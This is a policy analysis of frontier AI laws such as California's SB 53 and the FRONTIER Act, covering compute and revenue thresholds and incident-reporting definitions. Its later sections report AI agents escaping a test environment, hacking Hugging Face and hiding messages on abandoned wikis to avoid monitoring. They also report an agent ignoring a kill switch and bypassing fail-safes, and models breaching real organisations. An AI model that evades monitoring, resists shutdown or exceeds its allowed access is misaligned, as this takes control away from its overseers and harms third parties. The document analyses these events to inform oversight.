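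The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only six months after GLM-4.7. GLM-5.2 would have needed 23 times GLM-4.7's compute to exceed 10^26 FLOP, but little more than twice as much to exceed 10^25. It is harder to infer where Mistral Large 4 falls relative to these thresholds, and the Commission may know even if the public does not.

### How far behind they are

Nobody regularly measures how far the best model trained with less than 10^26 operations trails the best model overall. The nearest substitute is the lag between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all the leading open-weight models are below that threshold. This lag may overstate the gap, since some closed models are below the threshold too. GPT-5, which had the highest score on Epoch's index when it came out, was probably one of them.

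In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the latest date on which the leading model overall was not significantly better. When the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag was six months. The average gap in ECI scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch warns that the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and companies sometimes keep their best closed models unreleased.

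The measured gap is noticeably larger on private tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months on reasoning. On a public mathematics test, V4-Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The newsletter Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simple setups, not in the coding tools that developers train them to use, so neither group's estimate fully reflects how people use the models.

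For a law about catastrophic risk, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months.

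AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, but V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. "Four to seven months" is therefore a fair summary of GLM-5.2's lag but understates V4-Pro's.

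The short tasks are better evidence that open models have caught up on ordinary hacking than on the hardest kind, since only eight of the 70 were at expert level. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a weaker open model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

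### Do new dangers appear first in the largest models?

Defenders of a high threshold can accept all this and still argue that a frontier law should apply where a danger first appears, because nobody yet knows how capable the model is of causing harm or which safeguards work. By the time smaller models catch up, the first developer's tests and reports may have shown everyone else what to protect.

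The cyber evidence for this is fairly good. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. Three months later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3, the strongest open-weight model of the time, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the most capable closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. On the simulated network, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for those closed models.

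But this evidence is about the most capable models, which aren't necessarily the ones trained with the most compute. No reliable public compute figures exist for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Both may well be above 10^26 operations, but what happened in the summer of 2025 is a reason not to assume so.

The head start is also short. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. By October, Epoch AI had measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also summarizes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 read Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

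How much the high threshold misses depends on the kind of harm. An AI system that deceives its developer or escapes the developer's control is most worrying when the ability is new, so a law aimed at the frontier is well suited to that risk. Misuse by outsiders can get worse after the frontier has moved on. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor users and ban some of them, but once a company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a private copy, and the company cannot take the weights back.

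Suppose a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations gains a dangerous hacking ability in January 2027, and an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^25 matches it in August. California's law would require the closed model's developer to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, which could give software companies seven months to fix their products. From August, criminals could use the ability without anyone monitoring them, and the open-weight model's developer would have no duties under the law for that model.

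## Which companies a revenue test includes and leaves out

Under the state laws, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million have the full set of duties, and the rest have only the short list. California raised the threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million in September 2025. Company accounts that have since become public suggest that the increase exempted no known developer from the full set in 2026, the law's first year. It would have exempted Anthropic if the law had taken effect a year earlier.

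### Fourteen developers

Anthropic's revenue figures are the best available because the company has filed to sell shares to the public, and accountants have to audit the annual figures in such a filing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Reuters' *Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) relied on unnamed people for OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and its projection of more than $12 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimated that AI companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made less than $100 million in 2024. That estimate counts only what outside customers pay for a company's own models, not income from other sources such as advertising or rockets.

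The table includes three young laboratories with rich investors: Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati; and Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. Zhipu is the Chinese company also known as Z.ai.

| Company | Model above 10^26? | 2025 revenue with affiliates | Above $100 million, $500 million, $5 billion? | Model above the EU's 10^25? | Own safety framework? |
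| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Probably | Over $12 billion (projection, unaudited) | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably | $4.585 billion | Yes, yes, no | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Plausible, no public estimate | Far above $5 billion | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Plausible, no public estimate | Far above $5 billion | Yes, yes, yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, Grok 3 | Unknown, but above $5 billion if SpaceX counts | Probably all three | Yes | Yes |
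| Microsoft | Unknown | Far above $5 billion | Yes, yes, yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Amazon | Unknown | Far above $5 billion | Yes, yes, yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably no, no | Yes | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown, probably no, no | Too close to call | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | Almost certainly not | Unknown | Unknown, probably no, no | Probably | Unknown |
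| Zhipu | Almost certainly not | Unknown | Unknown, probably no, no | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Probably none | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably no, no | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably no, no | Unknown | Unknown |

The revenue answers for the last seven companies are partly guesswork. A company with less than $100 million in revenue in 2024 had to grow more than fivefold to pass $500 million in 2025. Growth that fast is rare, though Anthropic grew twelvefold that year.

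The revenue test can reduce a company's duties only if the company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. It hardly matters for the three Chinese companies, because their known models are below that threshold. DeepSeek would have no duties even if California lowered its revenue figure to zero. Of the companies in the table, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection are the most likely to benefit, if any of them has begun such a run. Each has raised billions of dollars from investors and can afford the run, which would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour.

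A test of $5 billion in a single year would have put Anthropic in the lower tier for 2026. The FRONTIER Act instead adds up three years of revenue, and Anthropic's total for 2023 to 2025 was 41 + 386 + 4,585 = $5,012 million. On 1 January 2026, the company would have passed the bill's revenue test for very large developers by $12 million. The bill also requires $10 billion of AI development spending over the same three years. Anthropic's revenue and operating losses imply total operating costs of about $16.6 billion for that period, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement, so whether it met the spending test would have depended on how much of the rest counted as development. The company took in another $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which put it well above the revenue threshold.

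### Whose revenue counts

SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, objects that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, and argues that the test discourages them from building their own frontier models. Few of these companies are likely to be affected, because a company has no duties until it starts training a model above 10^26 operations, and the post itself expects nearly all of them to license somebody else's model. A company that spent $139 million on a training run could presumably also afford to write a safety framework.

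Counting only AI revenue would be worse, because it could leave out Meta. The company earns nearly all its money from advertising, so its AI revenue might fall below $500 million however powerful its models were. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this by also covering developers that spend heavily on research.

Affiliates' revenue matters most for a laboratory with few sales and a rich owner. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines affiliates by control but does not define control. If Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's total, and xAI is a large frontier developer even if it sells very little. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's income would probably count toward DeepSeek's total if DeepSeek passed the compute threshold.

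The revenue of an investor without control does not count, so a laboratory can take any amount of money from such an investor and stay in the lower tier, even if the investor is a giant company. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and if their revenue had counted, Anthropic would have passed the test years ago. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* describes a plan for the seven co-founders to direct one share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, which would make it hard to argue that any outside investor controls the company.

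*More on SB 53* also warns that a large company could pay a small, exempt one to do the regulated work. This is possible, but the payment would count as the small company's revenue. If each customer paid $139 million for a training run, four customers in a year would take the small company past $500 million.

SB 53 does not define gross revenue either. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to a laboratory's model and the provider keeps $30, the laboratory might count $100 or $70 as revenue. For a company near the threshold, that choice could determine its tier.

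### The delay from using last year's revenue

SB 53's revenue test uses a company's revenue for the whole preceding calendar year, so a law like it would not have counted Anthropic as a large developer at any time in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, but it was growing fast. Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo report in *Anthropic’s Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering ‘Manus’ Sensation* that its annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $1.4 billion by March 2025. It took in $1.163 billion in the first six months of 2025. Under the $100 million test in the July draft, Anthropic would have counted as large all year.

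In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which may have been its first model above 10^26 operations. If a law like SB 53 had been in force then, the company would have had to publish only the basic transparency report for that model, without a summary of its risk assessments. In practice the revenue test did not exempt Anthropic, because SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and the company's 2025 revenue was more than nine times the threshold.

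The gap between run rate and annual revenue is widest for the fastest-growing companies. If a company's sales grow steadily by a factor of g over a year, its revenue for that year is (1 − 1/g) / ln g times its year-end run rate. For Anthropic in 2024, g was about 9.4, which gives a ratio of 0.40. Revenue of $386 million then implies a year-end run rate of about $970 million, close to the reported figure.

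The same formula gives the highest run rate a company can have on 1 January without counting as large that year.

| Growth per year | Highest run rate on 1 January | Revenue during that year if growth continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2-fold | $547 million | $600 million |
| 2-fold | $693 million | $1 billion |
| 3-fold | $824 million | $1.5 billion |
| 10-fold | $1.28 billion | $5 billion |

A company reaches a run rate of $500 million when it takes in about $42 million a month. At the growth rates in the table, it becomes a large frontier developer about five to eighteen months later. Anthropic probably reached that run rate around September 2024, so it would have become a large frontier developer nearly sixteen months later.

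In Illinois the audit comes later still. Skadden notes that a company must hire an auditor by the general start date of 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that becomes large on 1 January 2029 therefore has until 1 April that year.

Legislators could shorten the delay without changing the $500 million figure by counting revenue over the previous twelve months instead of the previous calendar year. Under a test applied at the end of every month, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold around February 2025, more than ten months earlier than under the calendar-year rule. Companies would have to check their accounts monthly, but businesses of that size already do.

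### What smaller frontier developers still owe

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has a few duties in California. It must publish a basic transparency report for each frontier model it deploys, report critical safety incidents, be truthful about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers' rights.

SB 53, as enacted, requires incident reports and a basic transparency report from every frontier developer. But Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large frontier developers, and *More on SB 53* describes the whole transparency report the same way.

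SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the law. It protects reports about dangers from any foundation model, including those below 10^26 operations, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. If a covered employee shows that such a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

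New York gives smaller developers similar reporting duties but has fewer ways to enforce them. In the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the penalties section covers only large frontier developers, and the act does not let private parties sue. It also has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Prosecutors in both states might be able to use more general laws against unlawful business practices, but neither frontier law sets a penalty for smaller developers.

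The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap because it has no revenue test. A company in California's lower tier has trained, or is training, a model with at least ten times the compute of the EU's threshold. If it sells access to that model in Europe, it will ordinarily have the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, however little it earns. But those duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own researchers may have few duties in Europe, and in California may only have to report incidents, make truthful statements and protect whistleblowers.

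Voluntary frameworks are a weaker substitute. The findings in SB 53 acknowledge that the major developers adopted them before the law required it, but add that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. California can now fine a large frontier developer that breaks its framework, but a smaller one can drop its framework at any time, provided it does not mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

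### The arguments for a revenue test

Supporters of a revenue test argue that large companies can best afford the cost of compliance. Caputo (2025) describes a similar appeal of rules based on huge training runs, which keep the burden on "big companies that can best bear" it. Much of the cost is fixed. If a framework, its yearly review and the related reports cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but 17 percent for one that takes in $30 million.

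But revenue is a poor measure of what an AI laboratory can afford. The company with $30 million in sales must have found another $109 million just to pay for its training run. Another $5 million for compliance is small by comparison, and investors' money can cover it as well as revenue can. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to aim the definition of a large frontier developer at "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $2 billion in the bank and no customers is well-resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department could recommend a test of funding or spending that fits the law's purpose.

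A revenue test also protects new companies from rules that established ones can absorb more easily. *More on SB 53* accepts that there is a practical case for this, although it holds that the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. Its main criticism is that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean startup trained it. That is true of the model itself, but the total risk may be lower when a company has few customers, because fewer people use its models and some harms depend on widespread use. But a model that is stolen or escapes its developer's control could be just as dangerous even if it had no customers.

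The strongest practical argument for a revenue test is that it gives companies certainty. On 1 January a company knows roughly what it earned last year, and that figure will not change for the next twelve months. Outsiders have much more trouble telling whether a company is covered, because most AI laboratories are private and do not publish accounts. Anthropic's 2024 revenue became public in 2026, and anyone who had used its reported run rate in early 2025 to guess whether it was covered would have been wrong.

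Critics add that such a test penalizes growth. A company whose revenue passes $500 million becomes subject all at once to requirements for a framework and risk summaries, and to possible fines. In New York it must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. It is hard to imagine a frontier laboratory turning away $100 million of business to save $5 million in compliance costs, though a slow-growing company could be tempted to hold its sales at $495 million. The incentive to stay small would be stronger if large developers also faced long delays before they could release a model, which the state laws do not impose.

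### Companies that spend far more than they earn

Anthropic's own history shows how long a serious frontier laboratory can have low revenue and high spending.

| Year | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | $592 million | $14.40 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.37 billion | $8.70 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $12.65 billion | $2.80 |

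A revenue test could also keep a new laboratory in the lower tier during the years when it was spending billions of dollars to catch up. A company trains its model before it can sell it, so dangerous abilities may appear before the company has many customers.

A test of research spending would reach such companies sooner. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic would have met this test in 2024 if at least 30 percent of its operating costs were for such research. It very likely did. Reuters reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times the 2024 amount, although some of that spending went to serving customers.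 Because the test includes planned spending, a law with this wording could have covered Anthropic from January 2024, two years before a $500 million revenue test would have.

The $1 billion spending threshold is only an illustration, and it would miss some important companies. A laboratory that raises $2 billion and spends it evenly over four years has $500 million a year, enough for three training runs of 10^26 operations at $139 million each, with money left for salaries. A $200 million threshold would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover nearly every company with a model above 10^26 operations, so the spending test would add little to the compute threshold. Neither spending threshold would cover an efficient developer such as Moonshot if it could keep its research costs low.

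Spending is also harder to check than revenue. Company accounts usually report research and development as a single figure, but the sample wording covers only work aimed at broad, human-like abilities. A company near the threshold could describe some of its research as product engineering to stay below it.

The compute-cost tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had a similar weakness. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can game a threshold if they are allowed to count only the final training run and leave out repeated computations and discarded branches. A developer that trains three versions of a model for $60 million each and releases the best has spent $180 million, but it falls below a $100 million threshold if only the released version counts. An annual test of all research spending avoids this problem because it includes the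 money spent on the discarded versions.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want legislators to go further and regulate mainly the company rather than the model. They compare AI development with banking, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the whole institution. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products, which works because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. An AI system can become dangerous overnight if its developer's security fails or somebody finds a way around its safeguards.

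Some of their examples involve no particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithmic secret, fail to screen employees who intend sabotage, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Others involve several models. One model might be an excellent autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. The two could be alarming together even if neither looks alarming in its own report.

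SB 53 is already partly a law of this kind. Its framework must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights, and its upper tier depends on the company's size. But the framework applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months and was probably below that threshold. A law that covered a company's whole research program could require the company to assess a model like o3-mini, and would restore much of what California removed in September 2025.

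They also argue that a company-based trigger would need updating less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. But Anthropic's operating costs rose 21-fold between 2023 and 2025. If other laboratories' costs grow similarly, a fixed spending threshold will cover more of them every year, much as a fixed compute threshold covers more models.

If a leading developer finds a way to train better models with less compute, its newest model can fall below a compute trigger of 10^26 operations. A spending trigger will probably still cover the company, because it is likely to spend the savings on more research. Smaller companies that copy the discovery may never spend $1 billion, so company-based regulation is a poor way to find a dangerous newcomer, although it works well for keeping track of today's leaders.

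A more recent proposal, published by Lawfare, would create a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. A company could appeal the body's decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Every frontier developer would have to join, so the law creating the body would not need a revenue cutoff, but it would still have to define a frontier developer.

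## Harm definitions applied to the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic probably both count as large frontier developers under SB 53, the category that carries the full set of duties. In 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Whether they had to report those events to California depends on how the law defines harm, and raising or lowering the compute and revenue thresholds would not change that.

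The definition affects more than incident reports. A developer's framework and risk summaries have to cover only catastrophic risks. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects warnings about a danger to the public only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. If an engineer warned that a model could help someone poison 20 people, the harm would fall below the 50-casualty threshold, and the chapter wouldn't protect the engineer unless the company had also broken the act. California's general whistleblower law might still help, but only if the engineer reasonably believed that someone had violated a law.

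### What counts as a catastrophe

The definitions differ in much more than their figures. The table compares SB 53 with three other texts: SB 1047, from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024); the June draft, from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026); and the FRONTIER Act, which followed the June draft.

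| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Must be a single incident? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Link to the model | Caused or materially enabled | Materially contributed | "As a result of" the model's conduct | Materially contributed |
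| Help with a human's cyberattack | Covered, for critical infrastructure | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, for a "cyber weapon" |
| Causes not on the list | Covered, if comparably grave | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Lost share value | Not excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |

The original text of New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

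SB 53's casualty figure was also 100 until September 2025, when legislators cut it to 50. That widened the definition, but other edits in the same round narrowed it. The July text covered harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the September text kept only "incident". Suppose a model running without supervision cheats a million people out of $2,000 each over a year, for a total of $2 billion. A court would have had little trouble calling that a scheme, but would find it much harder to call it a single incident. The June draft had no single-incident limit, so the losses could be added together, but the FRONTIER Act restored the limit.

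The September edit to the cyberattack provision may matter more. In July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang chose the targets, had a model write the attack code and approved each step, its attack on a hospital network could do $3 billion of damage without counting as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the model gave precise instructions and the hospitals were critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the model gave help with a "cyber weapon" that was not publicly available, although the bill does not define that term.

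Legislators may have made the change because programmers and criminals use many of the same skills, and a developer cannot easily tell which customers are defending a network and which are attacking one. But chemistry and biology have the same problem, and SB 53 still covers expert help to a human attacker in those fields.

All four texts make some allowance for information available elsewhere, but they differ in how they treat information from other AI models. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from a source other than a *covered* model. An open-weight model below the compute threshold was not a covered model, so a large developer could have pointed to it as a public source. SB 53 excludes information only if it is available from a source other than a *foundation* model, whatever its size. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's advice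 on making a weapon by showing that a smaller chatbot gives the same advice. The June draft covered only weapons assistance that was "not publicly available", so it is unclear whether a free chatbot counts as a public source.

Excluding lost share value keeps a fall in a company's stock price from counting as a catastrophe. If news of a break-in cut the value of a $20 billion company by a tenth, its shareholders would lose $2 billion even if the intruder damaged nothing. The June draft counted intangible property and had no such exclusion, so a lawyer could have argued that the loss crossed its threshold.

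It is harder to say whether the draft's "as a result of" was broader or narrower than "materially contribute". If a model helped someone with two of the thirty steps in making a biological weapon, that help could be a material contribution, but the developer might argue that the deaths were not a result of it.

### The actual-harm edit

A developer's duty to report depends on a second definition, that of a critical safety incident. In September 2025 California's legislators narrowed three of the definition's four categories. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", which is true of two of the three changes. The table shows all three, along with the other bills.

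| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals model weights | Report if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report | Report only if death or bodily injury results | Report | Report |
| Developer loses control of a model | Same test | Report if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Report only if death or bodily injury results | Report | Report |
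| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | Same test | Report | Report only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not listed | Same as enacted SB 53 |
| Safeguards fail | Same test | Not listed | Not listed | Report | Not listed |
| Catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Report | Report | Report | Not listed | Report |

The deception branches in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

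The change to weight theft is the hardest to defend. Copying a model's weights does not in itself injure anyone. Suppose someone steals the weights in March and uses them in October to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft becomes a critical safety incident in October at the earliest, and the developer does not have to report it until it discovers the connection. A report in March could have warned hospitals and other developers before the attack.

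The case for limiting reports about loss of control is stronger, because none of these texts defines the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads the FRONTIER Act's version as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The post does not claim legal expertise, but its reading is a natural one. Under that reading, if a developer ran 10,000 tests a day and a model escaped in one of every 100,000, the company would file about 37 reports a year, few enough for officials to read.

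The June draft's branch on failed safeguards could have produced far more reports. A user who tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question has arguably made a safeguard fail. A company with 100 million conversations a day and one such failure per million would have to file 100 reports a day. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were probably sensible to drop this branch, but limiting it to serious failures would have been better.

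The June draft also had no deception branch, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. Its branch on failed safeguards would have covered some deception, such as a model hiding its activity from monitoring. But if staff caught the model trying to deceive them, the safeguard had worked, and the company would have had nothing to report. The FRONTIER Act restored the deception branch with California's condition about increased catastrophic risk. Like the June draft, it does not require harm in cases of stolen weights or loss of control.

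### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that several agents worked together and left each other messages on defunct web pages and old wikis. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

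SB 53 was the only one of these texts in force at the time. Assuming at least one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the four branches of SB 53's harm definition apply as follows.

- Stolen weights. This branch concerns the weights of a frontier model, and it requires death or bodily injury. Hugging Face stores many models, but most leading open-weight models are below the compute threshold, and the published accounts describe a computer intrusion with no injuries.
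- Harm from a catastrophic risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the recent incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage.
- Loss of control. OpenAI's agents left the environment they were supposed to stay in, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense. Without an injury, it is not reportable.
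- Deception. This is the only branch that OpenAI might have had to report under, and every part of it is open to argument.

Messages on abandoned wikis look like an attempt to avoid monitoring, but hiding from a developer is not quite the same as deceiving it. The test was meant to measure hacking ability and presumably not to elicit deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably does not apply, though OpenAI could argue that such a test is partly meant to elicit escape attempts. The last condition is a material increase in catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack on a real company is fairly good evidence of that. But the state would have to connect the attack to a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

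Under SB 53's July 2025 text, OpenAI would probably have had to report this incident. That text counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems could well have qualified. Its deception branch also had no catastrophic-risk condition. Because of the September edit, OpenAI could plausibly leave the incident unreported.

Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in too, since the models did something nobody had asked for and the controls meant to contain them failed. The state would still have had to show that the incident increased the risk of critical harm. The original RAISE Act had a similar test. Under the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control alone would be enough to require a report.

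Tom's Hardware also describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before staff stopped it by hand. Under SB 53, a developer may find it easier to leave an incident unreported if the agent openly resists shutdown than if it pretends to comply, because open resistance is not deception. The loss-of-control branch would cover open resistance only if someone got hurt.

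### Anthropic's tests and a government portal

In the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, two Claude models and an internal model got into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 computers.

If a developer tells a model to attack a practice target and mistakenly leaves a real company's network within reach, the model may be doing what it was told. Anthropic lost control of the test, but less clearly of the model. Nothing in that account suggests the models deceived Anthropic, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. Whether the FRONTIER Act would require one depends on how a court interpreted "loss of control". The June draft was stronger here, because a faulty barrier between a test and the internet is plausibly a failure of risk-mitigation measures. SB 1047's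 clause on the critical failure of technical or administrative controls fits the case best, though it had the same condition about increased risk.

OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in September. If an agent went further and copied a million patients' records from a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, without altering them, nobody would be injured, and the copying probably wouldn't damage or destroy any property. Even if a court treated the records as property, each would have to be worth more than $1,000 on average for the loss to exceed $1 billion. None of the harm definitions mentions privacy, although other laws do protect medical records.

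| Would the developer have to report? | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Copied Medicare records (invented case) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Probably | Arguable | Arguable |
| SB 53, enacted | Arguable, for deception only | Probably not | Probably not |
| June draft | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Arguable | Probably |

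The answers for the third case assume that the agent went beyond its instructions and did not deceive its developer.

SB 53 makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported these events to the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's first summary, due by 1 January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated. If it lists no incidents for 2026, readers will not know whether the companies judged that the definition did not apply or failed to file required reports. Members of the public can also report incidents, so somebody at Hugging Face could have reported the break-in, but the office does not have to review reports from the public.

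Some legislators think the break-in exposed a gap in the legislation. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models. The bill already covers loss of control, but a containment clause could settle whether it also covers cases like Anthropic's, where the barrier failed but the model may not have disobeyed anyone.

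### The same figures as a condition for blocking a model

Anthropic's leaked AEGIS draft used 50 casualties and $1 billion as thresholds for government intervention. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a court could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

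Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026: *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Encode, then called Encode Justice, had helped sponsor SB 53, which contains the same figures. Its two positions are consistent, because SB 53 creates no power to stop models and so does not use the figures to limit one.

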